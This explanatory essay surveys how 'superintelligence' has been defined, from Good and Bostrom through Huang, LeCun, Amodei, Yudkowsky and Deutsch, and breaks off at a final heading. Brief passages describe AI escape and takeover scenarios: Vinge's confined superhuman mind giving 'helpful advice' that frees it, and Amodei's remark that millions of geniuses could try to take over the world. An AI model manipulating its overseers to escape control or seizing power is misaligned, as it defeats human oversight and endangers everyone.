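# What "superintelligence" means: many smarter minds at one's disposal, or a mind beyond any human's

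## What the word has meant since 1965

Superintelligence usually means intelligence far above the human level, most often in a machine, but people apply the word to different things. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described his own staff as superintelligent in their fields, according to the transcript in GamesBeat's *In the future, we will all manage our own AI agents* (2025). Researchers mostly use the word for a mind better than the best human at practically everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions many of them start from, wrote in the 1990s that even a whole company does not qualify. AI firms have named laboratories after superintelligence, and since September 2026 US federal documents have used the word for all AI.

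### From Turing to Bostrom

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea to a warning Alan Turing gave in 1951, before the current vocabulary existed. Turing reasoned that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and humanity would feel humbled even if people could still cut the power. He did not name such a machine or say how much more intelligent it would have to be.

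I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used the definition to argue that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human ability far behind. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The article grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and Good finished a first draft in April 1963, according to the blog post *Good 1964*.

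Good's definition requires all-round superiority, and most later researchers have followed him. But a machine that was better than everyone at designing machines would be enough to start the intelligence explosion he predicted, even if it were bad at poetry, diplomacy and cooking.

Good's adjective did not last. Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from doing original science to showing good judgment and dealing with people. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a lump of cultured brain tissue. In the revised version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom added that the definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and excludes companies and the scientific community. He granted that these can do things no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects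 and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain; for instance, you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

The wording changed slightly over time. Bostrom's *FAQ*, posted to a mailing list in August 1998, replaced "much smarter than" with "greatly outperforms". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he tentatively defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This version no longer mentions the *best* humans, but the omission seems unlikely to matter because the intellect must still "greatly" exceed humans in "virtually all" domains. None of the versions specifies a unit for measuring intelligence or how large the difference must be.

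### Three forms

The 2014 book also separates three ways for a mind to be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide that summarizes the chapter, compares them to the ways a person can be a better baker, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and the outside world would seem to it to move very slowly.

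A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organized so that the whole performs far better than any of them. It does best on work that can be split into parts. A million clerks could index a giant archive in a day by taking a shelf each, while one clerk would need several lifetimes. Adding minds or organizing them better improves the system.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. The usual comparison is with other animals. Neither one chimpanzee nor a thousand could follow a geometry proof, however long they had. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass chimpanzees, and could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

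Bostrom thought that the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is good at from the start, but have the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could eventually build the other two. If so, the distinction may matter little in the long run, but it matters a good deal while someone has only one of the three.

The collective form fits poorly with Bostrom's paper of the 1990s, which excluded companies. He later included groups, but on terms that no existing group meets. The system's performance must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, in the book's wording as quoted by EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. "Current" fixes the standard at the early twenty-first century. Bostrom remarked that, against a Pleistocene baseline, humanity today could pass for something close to a collective superintelligence. Neither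 Nvidia's staff nor the whole of present-day science meets the current standard.

### Where "AGI" came from

A second term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has come into use alongside the first, and the two have become confused. AGI roughly means AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Its first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud was worried about armies and arms factories that could run without people, and he needed a name for the software that would replace the people. He defined AGI, conscious or not, as AI that can "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

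"Rival or surpass" covers two very different machines, one that matches human intelligence and one that exceeds it. Gubrud grouped them because he concluded that a machine that matched people would probably overtake them. Even a computer that merely reproduced human intelligence would never tire or lose concentration, and it would have immediate access to databases and fast calculation. Its owners could copy it without spending twenty years educating each copy, and could set large networks of copies to work on one problem. He expected real systems to develop along odd paths and bypass human equivalence altogether.

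The term was then invented again. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread it, described this in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

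One of those alternatives was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favored. Goertzel objected that it implied everybody else's systems were weak, which seemed rude, and that philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also acknowledged that "AGI" was flawed, since no real-world intelligence is ever totally general and nobody is quite sure what intelligence is. "AGI" still caught on among computer scientists frustrated with the state of their field, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. *agi (disambiguation)* reports that by 2011 Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were endorsing it as the emerging term of art for "real" AI.

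People came to use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably for several reasons. The simplest is that many definitions of AGI set a minimum level of ability but no maximum. For example, Google DeepMind's definition, one of a number collected by the policy researcher Helen Toner, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Any superintelligence in Bostrom's sense meets that definition, so a speaker can correctly call it an AGI.

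The standard for AGI has also risen. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and adds that no human has this kind of intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence from the 1990s differs from this mainly in the word "much". Some writers make no distinction at all. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence" and "AGI" as synonyms and defines them in nearly Bostrom's 2014 wording. Researchers who want to distinguish the terms often write "artificial superintelligence", or ASI, for AI far above human level across nearly all domains.

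### Two tools from philosophy

People use "superintelligence" so differently that it helps to know what changing a definition can accomplish, and whether they disagree about anything besides the word's meaning. Philosophers have worked on both questions.

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson took up the first in a 1938 article, *Persuasive Definitions*. He distinguished what a word describes from the feelings it arouses. A persuasive definition changes what the word describes but keeps the feelings, which then attach to something new. Stevenson's example was "culture". Suppose people in some community call a person cultured for being widely read and knowing the arts, and the word has become a compliment. Then someone who cares more about imagination than reading announces that the *true* meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity. If the others accept this, they come to admire a different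 set of people without anyone having argued that those people deserve it. Stevenson thought that "true" and "real" were common signs of a persuasive definition, and that people could give one without realizing it.

By that sign, the early talk of "real AI" is worth re-examining. It implied that what most AI researchers were building was not real AI, which is presumably why Goertzel thought the title would cause trouble. Good's definition is different because he made up a word and said what he would mean by it, and people have few feelings about a new word. "Superintelligence" now evokes both awe and dread. Someone who applies it to a helpful colleague may keep the awe and lose the dread, and someone who applies it to a product may be using the awe to make the product seem more impressive. An unusual definition alone does not prove that a particular speaker is doing either, so we would also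 need evidence about that speaker.

The second tool is a test from the philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) for whether two people who disagree over a sentence only mean different things by one of its words. They stop using that word and its synonyms, then look for a part of their original disagreement that they can still state without those words. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise it was verbal.

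For example, the seller of a used car might call it reliable while the buyer says it isn't. If they stop using the word "reliable", they might find that both expect the car to start every morning and to need $800 of repairs a year, and that the seller thinks this is fine for a car of its age. Then they agree about the car and were only using the word for different standards. But if the buyer says the gearbox will fail by spring and the seller says it won't, they still disagree without the word, and a mechanic could look into it.

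The test is limited because some concepts are so basic that no simpler words exist to restate them, and the parties may still disagree when they have no other words left to use. "Superintelligent" is probably not one of these concepts, since people can talk about tasks, speeds and error rates instead. Chalmers also did not hold that verbal disputes are always pointless. If a statute or a contract contains the word, a lot of money or power can depend on its meaning.

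Huang's remark shows how a dispute can be partly about a word and partly about substance. Without the word "superintelligence", he is saying that his engineers do their jobs better than he could, which no researcher would deny. He also expects AI systems to fit into people's lives much as those engineers fit into his. Plenty of researchers deny that, and avoiding the word would not settle the disagreement.

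### A ladder of comparisons

Much of the confusion about "superintelligence" comes from calling a mind "smarter" without saying than whom or at what. Four answers cover most uses of the word.

1. Smarter than me at one thing. Huang's engineers are here, and so is a pocket calculator.
2. Smarter than any human at one thing. The best chess programs have been here for decades.
3. Smarter than any human at nearly everything. Good's ultraintelligent machine belongs here, as does Bostrom's superintelligence of the 1990s.
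4. Smarter than all humans together. Keep the Future Human puts superintelligence here, as AI that outperforms collective human expertise, and Bostrom's collective form comes close.

The first rung gives a relative definition, because what counts as superintelligent depends on the speaker. The same engineer can be superintelligent to Huang and unremarkable to a colleague. The other rungs give absolute definitions, whose standards are the same for every speaker. No employee can meet them, because no human is smarter than every human, including themselves.

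A system on the second rung may beat every human at hundreds of tasks and still be nowhere near the third because of the things it cannot do. Keep the Future Human raises a related problem with the term "human level" AI, since people differ enormously at any given task, and an AI can be far above them in some respects and well below them in others.

The rungs also don't specify how far a system must surpass human experts. A system slightly better than the top expert in every field would be on the third rung and would count as a full AGI in Keep the Future Human. Bostrom would not call it a superintelligence, because he wanted "much smarter". Moving from the third rung to the fourth also need not involve a new kind of mind. As a bare minimum for superintelligence, Keep the Future Human suggests picturing a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100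 times human speed with enormous memory and very good coordination. In Bostrom's terms, that group differs from a single AGI mostly in speed and numbers.

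## The view that superintelligence means many smarter minds working for you

Huang made the remark about his staff at CES, the technology trade show, in January 2025, after a reporter asked whether the robots of the future would stand with humans or against them. Huang said they would stand with humans because people will build them that way. He called superintelligence "not unusual", saying that he was of average intelligence himself and had it all around him in his staff. According to the transcript in GamesBeat, he then predicted that everyone would have superintelligent AIs to help them write, plan supply chains, design chips and make podcasts at any hour. He acknowledged that people could misuse the technology, but said it was humans who were harmful.

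He used the comparison again soon afterwards to answer the fear that AI will take people's jobs. As Burleigh (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says everyone should get an AI tutor*, he told the journalist Cleo Abram that he was surrounded by thousands of "superhuman people" who did their work far better than he could. This had never made him think he was no longer necessary. It gave him the confidence to try more ambitious things, and he expected AI to do the same for everyone else.

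Jensen Huang gave the fullest version of this view on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2026 (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). He called intelligence "a commodity", and by intelligence he meant the functions of perceiving, understanding, reasoning and planning. At least sixty people report directly to him. He said that all of them were better educated than he was, knew their fields more deeply and were "superhuman to me", yet he coordinates their work. Huang, who washed dishes in his youth, asked what allows a dishwasher to do that. He answered that character, determination, compassion and a tolerance for pain are different from intelligence, and that people should value them more as intelligence becomes a commodity.

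Huang also said that he holds no one-on-one meetings with the sixty. He puts problems to the whole group, and the experts on memory, processors and optics work on them together, so that someone who knows about power supply can object to a cooling design before anyone builds it. He calls out anyone who stays quiet when they could have helped. He keeps his instructions to the wider company deliberately vague so that its 43,000 employees can improve on what he imagined.

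Huang uses phrases like "to me" and "from my perspective" about his staff, which puts them on the first rung of the ladder, smarter than he is at one thing. He also told Abram that they were the best in the world at what they do, which is a much higher standard but still a human one.

By September 2026 he was talking about machines and aiming for the second rung, smarter than any human at one thing. *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the All-In Summit technology conference, reports him saying that superintelligence had already arrived in some narrow fields. He said he needed a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that its accident rate was a tenth of the human one. He presumably meant the rate for ordinary drivers, not for the best driver alive, so this example may fall short of the second rung too.

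### LeCun's staff

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described superintelligence in the same way at an Nvidia conference in March 2025. According to Entrepreneur's *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*, he said that people would be the boss of future AI systems, "including superintelligence", and that everyone would have a staff of "superintelligent, beautiful people". He added that he liked working with people smarter than himself and called it the greatest thing in the world.

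He had said something similar in a social media post in May 2024, describing superintelligent AI as a "diligent problem solver serving us". In the same post, he wrote that it would not emerge in a single event and that nobody yet had anything close to a blueprint for it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also wrote in 2024 that each person would one day have a "personal AI team" of experts in different areas, which could, for example, coordinate their medical care.

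LeCun is harder to place on the ladder than Huang. His line about smarter colleagues is on the first rung. But those colleagues already exist, and he thinks superintelligent systems are a long way off, so he must mean something more by the word, probably the third rung, which is being smarter than any human at nearly everything. So his image of a staff seems to describe how people will live with superintelligence rather than define it. Huang comes closer to defining it, because he applies the word to the staff.

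### The argument

Neither of them set out a full argument for using the word this way, but their remarks suggest one:

1. What matters to a user is the work they can get done. Someone with a rare disease wants the right diagnosis, and doesn't care whether it comes from one brilliant doctor or a panel of forty.
2. Civilization's great achievements come from groups. No one person knows enough to design and build a modern AI computer, which is why Huang needs sixty specialists in the room.
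3. People already direct others who know more than they do. Huang has run Nvidia this way for over thirty years, and presidents, film directors and hospital managers do it too.
4. So if AI gives someone many minds that know more than they do, that person gets what people wanted from a superintelligence, and it is fair to use the word.

The second step is hard to deny. The scientific community may not be an intellect in Bostrom's sense, but it eradicated smallpox, which no individual could have done. There may be some problems that only a better mind could solve, not a larger group, but groups do seem able to solve a great many of the problems people care about.

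Huang does not think that having many agents is enough, though. He told Fridman that AGI had arrived, in the sense that an AI agent might create an app that briefly earned a fortune, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". So either the agents are not yet good enough or something has to organize them, and Huang presumably thinks that the work he does as chief executive is part of what is missing.

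The third step assumes that AIs take direction roughly as employees do, which is uncertain. Even if they do, the fourth step doesn't follow, because two things can be equally useful to someone without being the same thing. A well can supply a village with water, as a river can, but that doesn't make the well a river. The first three steps give good reasons to want a staff of AIs, but we also need a workable definition to justify calling that staff "superintelligence".

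### Testing it as a definition

If superintelligence meant having minds at your service that are smarter than you in their fields, people would have had it for thousands of years, and nobody would need to build it. Any rich patron would have it, and Philip II of Macedon would have had it when he hired Aristotle to teach his son. Every hospital patient would have it too, since the surgeon, the anesthetist and the pharmacist all know things that the patient doesn't.

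Because the definition is relative, whether a mind counts as superintelligent would also depend on the user. As a medical student learned more, fewer of her teachers would count as superintelligent, even though the teachers had not changed.

Huang could accept all of this. He said that superintelligence was "not unusual", and he can consistently use the word for something common. But in the same answer at CES he said that superintelligent AIs were the future. If he already has superintelligence, and so does any hospital patient, then he must be predicting something else, which could be a lower price, wider access or greater ability. These are very different predictions, and a listener can't tell from the word alone which one Huang is making.

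Good and Bostrom also describe superintelligence as a quality of a mind, while Huang describes it as something a person has around them. He is explicit that it leaves his own intelligence average. For some purposes, having superintelligence may still be better than being superintelligent, much as owning a library may be better than being learned.

This shift matters because a staff normally does what you ask. If superintelligence means a staff, then it works for us by definition, and a machine that outthought everyone but took no orders would not count. A definition cannot tell us whether such a machine will take orders. The reporter at CES wanted to know whose side the robots would be on, and comparing them to employees assumes they will be on ours.

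LeCun's own reason, as reported by Entrepreneur, is that he expects people to design superintelligence slowly and steadily, so that its only aim is to carry out the tasks humans give it. This is a prediction about engineering that could turn out to be false. In December 2023, OpenAI researchers had written that overseeing AI much smarter than its overseers was a core challenge. They and LeCun disagreed about how hard it is to keep such AI under human control, which a definition of superintelligence can't settle.

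Finally, the definition combines specialists whose abilities are all within the human range. Huang's sixty direct reports together know far more than any one person could, and they can design a whole computer, which none of them could do alone. But in optics the group is about as good as its best optics expert, perhaps a little better after colleagues point out mistakes. A room of world-class engineers equals the best humans in a few dozen fields but is no better than most people at treating malaria, for example, so it falls well short of Bostrom's standard.

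### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a version of the view that mostly escapes this last objection, because every member of his staff would surpass the human range. He set it out in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI might achieve if all goes well. He called it "powerful AI", since he thought "AGI" was imprecise and had collected too much hype, and summed it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It has these properties:

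- A single model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and it does so more skillfully than the most capable humans.
- It can go away and work for hours, days or weeks on a task, and ask for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
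- It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.
- The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it.
- Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, unless slow software or the physical world holds it back. Amodei based this on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty.
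- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as humans would, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

The first property makes Amodei's geniuses very different from Huang's staff. Nvidia's optics expert can't do the memory expert's job, while any of the geniuses could do either. A single copy is therefore on the third rung, or close to it, given that Amodei wrote "most relevant fields", not all.

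The whole country is probably on the fourth rung, smarter than all humans together. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, and at a hundred times human speed they would do as much as a hundred million. The world has far fewer scientists of Nobel quality than that. In Bostrom's terms, each copy would be a speed superintelligence, and the country would very likely be a collective one. It is less clear that the country would have quality superintelligence, because "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" could mean only slightly smarter.

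Amodei also doesn't assume that the geniuses work for anyone. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks, and asked readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate. They might be obedient, or they might have strange motives. If they chose to take over the world, he wrote, they would have "a fairly good shot" at it. He also avoids the problem with *having*, because he describes the minds before asking who controls them. Huang and Amodei both picture a large number of very clever workers, but Huang finds this reassuring. At the All-In Summit he called Amodei's latest forecasts of disaster unscientific and irresponsible, though 龙 notes that Huang thought the parts about safety deserved serious attention.

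### Does the country count as superintelligence?

People who follow Amodei closely disagree about this. In 2026 RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, published a post titled *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. RobertM took believing in superintelligence to mean thinking that intelligence beyond the human level is practical to build and would bring large gains in the power to steer the world. RobertM thought the achievements Amodei expected from his country of geniuses were too modest for someone who believed this.

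They are modest only by comparison, since Amodei expects most diseases to be defeated within five to ten years of powerful AI. But he thinks extra intelligence runs into limits, just as an air force gains little from more pilots once it runs out of planes. Cells grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time. Particle physicists are short of data, and Amodei doubts that they would do drastically better even if they were "superintelligent". Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict, laws and habits slow things down, and the laws of physics can't be broken. He expects intelligence to find ways past some of these obstacles eventually. In a later interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, which a commenter quoted under the post, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such problems than 100 million geniuses.

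Several commenters thought RobertM was using the wrong word. One said that a country of geniuses was pretty clearly superintelligence, and that Amodei merely expected it to solve things more slowly than others did. Another checked Bostrom's three forms and a couple of other definitions, and found that they all meant something much smarter than us and that none required it to transform the world. On this reading, Amodei believes in superintelligence but expects it to have less impact than RobertM does. RobertM replied that the country didn't qualify in the sense intended, but conceded that the post's definition failed to rule it out. RobertM also offered to use a different term for the idea that vastly greater intelligence can produce seemingly magical results very fast.

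The argument was mostly about what the word meant, and RobertM more or less agreed. The commenters seem to have the stronger case. Every rung of the ladder compares minds with other minds, while RobertM was talking about effects, and someone can expect a mind to exist without expecting it to have extraordinary effects.

If we apply Chalmers's test and drop the word "superintelligence", a real disagreement remains about whether a mind far beyond any genius could develop advanced nanotechnology in much less than a couple of decades, where millions of geniuses would be stuck waiting for experiments. RobertM's replies suggest it could, and Amodei is doubtful. One commenter divided the question into how intelligent a system can get, how strongly the world resists change, and whether a system that could transform the world would hold back.

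On the first part, another commenter pointed out that people differ enormously in ability even though their brains all weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts. It would be surprising if the limit for machine intelligence were just above the smartest people. That seems right to me, but a high limit would not by itself shorten a drug trial.

### Expertise for everyone

The best reply to the objection about patients and patrons is that hardly anyone else has experts like Huang's. They took decades to educate, nobody can copy them, and they all work for one company. If software could do their jobs, anyone could have the same sixty advisers. That would be new even if no single adviser were better than the human it replaced. Early printed books contained nothing better than the manuscripts they copied, but they changed Europe because far more people could own one.

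If Amodei's million copies, running at 100 times human speed, were shared equally among eight billion people, each person would get about two hours of a genius's attention a week. At ten times human speed, each would get about thirteen minutes. Two hours a week is much more than most people ever get from a leading specialist, but less than a staff would provide. Giving everyone sixty full-time experts would take over a thousand times as many copies, even at the higher speed.

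The price might fall quickly enough to make up much of the difference. Amodei gives the example of cell phones, which began as a technology for the rich but improved so fast that paying for a luxury model soon brought no advantage. Today most people have phones of similar quality. AI could go the same way, although having many AIs work for you, unlike using a phone, requires a large share of a datacenter.

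This reply also suggests a better definition: superintelligence would arrive when anyone can cheaply get work at least as good as the best human expert's, in any field. The standard would be the same for every speaker, and neither the hospital patient nor Philip of Macedon would meet it. But it would describe a society, as "literacy" and "electrification" do, whereas Good and Bostrom were describing a mind. A society could meet the standard without such a mind if cheap AI experts reached everyone but none surpassed the best humans. A mind that surpassed every human could also exist in a society that didn't meet the standard, if it were kept in a laboratory where only its owners could consult it.

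## The view that superintelligence is a mind beyond any human's

Amodei's country of geniuses would outnumber any human team and think much faster, but each genius might be only slightly better than a Nobel laureate. Many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a mind with ideas that no human could have, however many people worked on the problem and however long they took. Huang doesn't know what his optics expert knows, but he could have studied optics. In these researchers' view, no human could learn what a superintelligence knows, just as no dog could learn algebra.

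### Weak and strong superhumanity

The dog example comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. Imagine, he wrote, that you are confined to your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over a period of years, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Three years of your planning would feel to them like a minute and a half. The prisoner is an ordinary human with more time, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity".

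Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would be more than a fast human mind. He found it hard to describe, so he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight.

He then added, in parentheses, that a dog mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. This concession is important because it means that the dog is limited by how its mind works, and that speed might be enough for a mind that worked the right way. Much of the later argument is about whether human minds are like the dog's or like the rewired one.

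Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also thought such a mind would probably be a society of smaller minds, some of them very competent. So even his strong version of superintelligence contains many minds, and it differs from a company mainly in how closely they connect.

### What the animals suggest

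Bostrom's quality superintelligence is more or less Vinge's strong superhumanity. He explained it by comparing humans with elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees, whose brains are fast enough and in some cases larger than ours. In *Superintelligence* he also discussed people who lack one particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia can't recognize tunes but may be otherwise intelligent, and extra time to listen helps them little. Bostrom concluded that ordinary human talents depend on specialized circuits as well as general processing power. There may then be talents that no human has because no human has the circuits for them.

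The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* of 2016 illustrates the gap between species with an invented scale on which rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. Evolution took about fifty million years and several major changes in the brain to get from rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, and then only about five million years and minor changes to get to humans. Getting from the average person to Einstein took no further evolution. On this scale, a machine that kept improving would go from average to Einstein almost at once and then continue beyond him.

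The scale is only an illustration, and Alexander later became less sure of the idea. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes it as an argument he found really convincing when he first heard it. Chess programs took decades to get from beginner to world champion, so the human range isn't tiny at every skill. The short step from chimpanzee to human is also ambiguous. Another small change might make as big a difference, or humans may have crossed a threshold that a mind can only cross once.

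Bostrom distinguishes between a mind's direct reach, meaning the tasks it can do itself, and its indirect reach. Among the tasks within direct reach, speed helps most with long chains of steps that each depend on the one before. But Bostrom thought that some work needs quality. Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and an office building full of hack writers would probably not have produced its equal.

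A very fast researcher or a very large research institute could do the task indirectly, by working on AI until it had built a quality superintelligence and then giving it the task. Bostrom noted that present-day humanity may have the same indirect reach, if people can ever build a superintelligence of any form, though it would take us longer.

That seems right about what eventually gets done, but less so about who does it. If chimpanzees had bred the first humans, geometry would have been within their indirect reach, but it would still be odd to say that chimpanzees could do geometry. The humans also might not have worked on what the chimpanzees wanted.

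### Why a company doesn't qualify

A common reply is that companies are already superhuman minds. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that hypothetical superintelligences sound a lot like modern capitalism, because both pursue a goal relentlessly and ignore everything else people value. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) grants that both are optimizers that aren't human, but two optimizers can be equally single-minded without being equally intelligent.

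Yudkowsky compared their abilities one by one in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, written for a website that explained technical ideas. His case runs roughly like this:

1. Some work divides well among many people, and there a company far surpasses its members. Boeing's best airliner is much better than any that one Boeing engineer could design alone.
2. Other work doesn't divide. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, when no program could beat the top professionals, it would have picked its strongest player and played at about that person's level. The world champion would have won.
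3. Speed doesn't add up across people. Ten thousand employees can do more thinking than one, but none of them thinks any faster.
4. Strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft. Companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive.
5. A company can't do much to improve the brains it depends on. When it tries to improve how it thinks, it tends to get more bureaucracy.
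6. A superintelligence would surpass people at the work that doesn't divide as well as the work that does, so companies are not superintelligences.

Yudkowsky doesn't deny that companies have general intelligence, see the big picture and can model and deceive people, but they get all of these abilities from their staff. Organization adds specialization, easier teaching and colleagues who catch mistakes, but it doesn't combine the employees' brains into a single larger one. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists those three benefits among the gains from organization. Employees have to put their thoughts into words before anyone else can use them, whereas the parts of a single large mind could share far more information far faster.

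The educator Robert Miles makes a related point in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. SpaceX is superintelligent at rocket design because it designs better rockets than any one engineer could, but a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic in the same sense. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run Yudkowsky's research institute, also thought superintelligence required versatility. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* quotes his remark that only a weird organization could beat even the median human at everything humans do.

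The fourth premise is the weakest. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, which suggests that investors saw the mistake and the company didn't. But investors are also a group, and Yudkowsky considers their prices very hard to beat. So some groups think better than their members, at least about some questions, and companies may be poorly organized for strategy. A commenter on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggested that clever enough organization could even make many human-level minds emulate a greater one. Building a mind from lesser parts must be possible in at least some cases, since a brain consists of cells that understand nothing. The people in such an organization might not understand its thoughts, just as neurons don't understand ours.

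Alexander made a shorter argument in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences*, a 2015 blog post. No team of chimpanzees, however large, would learn to write, and no team of ordinary eight-year-olds would beat a chess grandmaster. More members bring more labor and opinions, but if a task needs a thought that no member can have, the team won't have it either. If some tasks are as far beyond us as writing is beyond chimpanzees, no human organization can do them, and a superintelligence would be a mind that could.

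The two examples differ because eight-year-olds can follow instructions that chimpanzees can't. A crowd of children could carry out a chess program by hand, with each child doing one small sum and passing on the answer. If each move took a trillion steps, a million children each doing one step a second would need about twelve days to make it, and they might well beat the grandmaster without understanding why.

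In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it toward chosen outcomes. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering problem, at least where there is room to do much better than people. Tic-tac-toe doesn't count, because people already play it perfectly. A company doesn't qualify as a superintelligence, because its advantage over individual people doesn't extend to almost every sort of problem. But the definition is based on results, not on how a mind gets them, so a human-like mind that was merely very fast could qualify if it were fast enough. People can accept this definition and still deny that a superintelligence would differ from human minds in kind.

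### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, rejects this view. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues from the fact that computers are universal. Given enough time and memory, a computer with a small set of basic operations can imitate any other computer step by step. An old laptop can therefore run a program written for a machine that didn't exist when the laptop was made, though perhaps very slowly. Deutsch says that all thinking is computation and that human brains are universal computers. He concludes that people can think anything an AGI can think, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalize.

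In *Surviving the Cosmos*, the writer Sam Harris (2016) asked David Deutsch about a superintelligent alien who tries to teach us and gets no further than we would in teaching quantum computing to a chicken. Deutsch replied that a chicken's neurons are about as fast as ours, but it lacks memory and the right knowledge, such as how to learn a language or what an explanation is. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain is already big enough, and that surgery on a tiny scale could in principle turn a chimpanzee into a person, though doing so would be immoral. If the alien's idea took up a terabyte and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes, he said, we could add memory, as people have been doing since they invented writing.

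Deutsch also has an answer to Bostrom's point about missing circuits. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he considered someone born without the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight. He argued that this part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that sent the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals would give the person the missing ability.

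Universal computation is only half of the argument, because a laptop is also a universal computer and doesn't explain anything. Deutsch also holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he argues that if only superhumans could explain some facts, the world would not really be explicable, and we might as well believe in the myth of Persephone. This seems too strong. When apes were the cleverest animals on Earth, none of them could understand quantum theory, but it was no more supernatural then than it is now. Elsewhere in the book, Deutsch is more careful and calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us.

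The claim also commits Deutsch to a surprising view of human differences. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could learn it, much as his own relatives, when they had to emigrate, learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch answered that adoptive parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait the twins share. That is possible, but he couldn't say what the trait was.

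### Possible in principle

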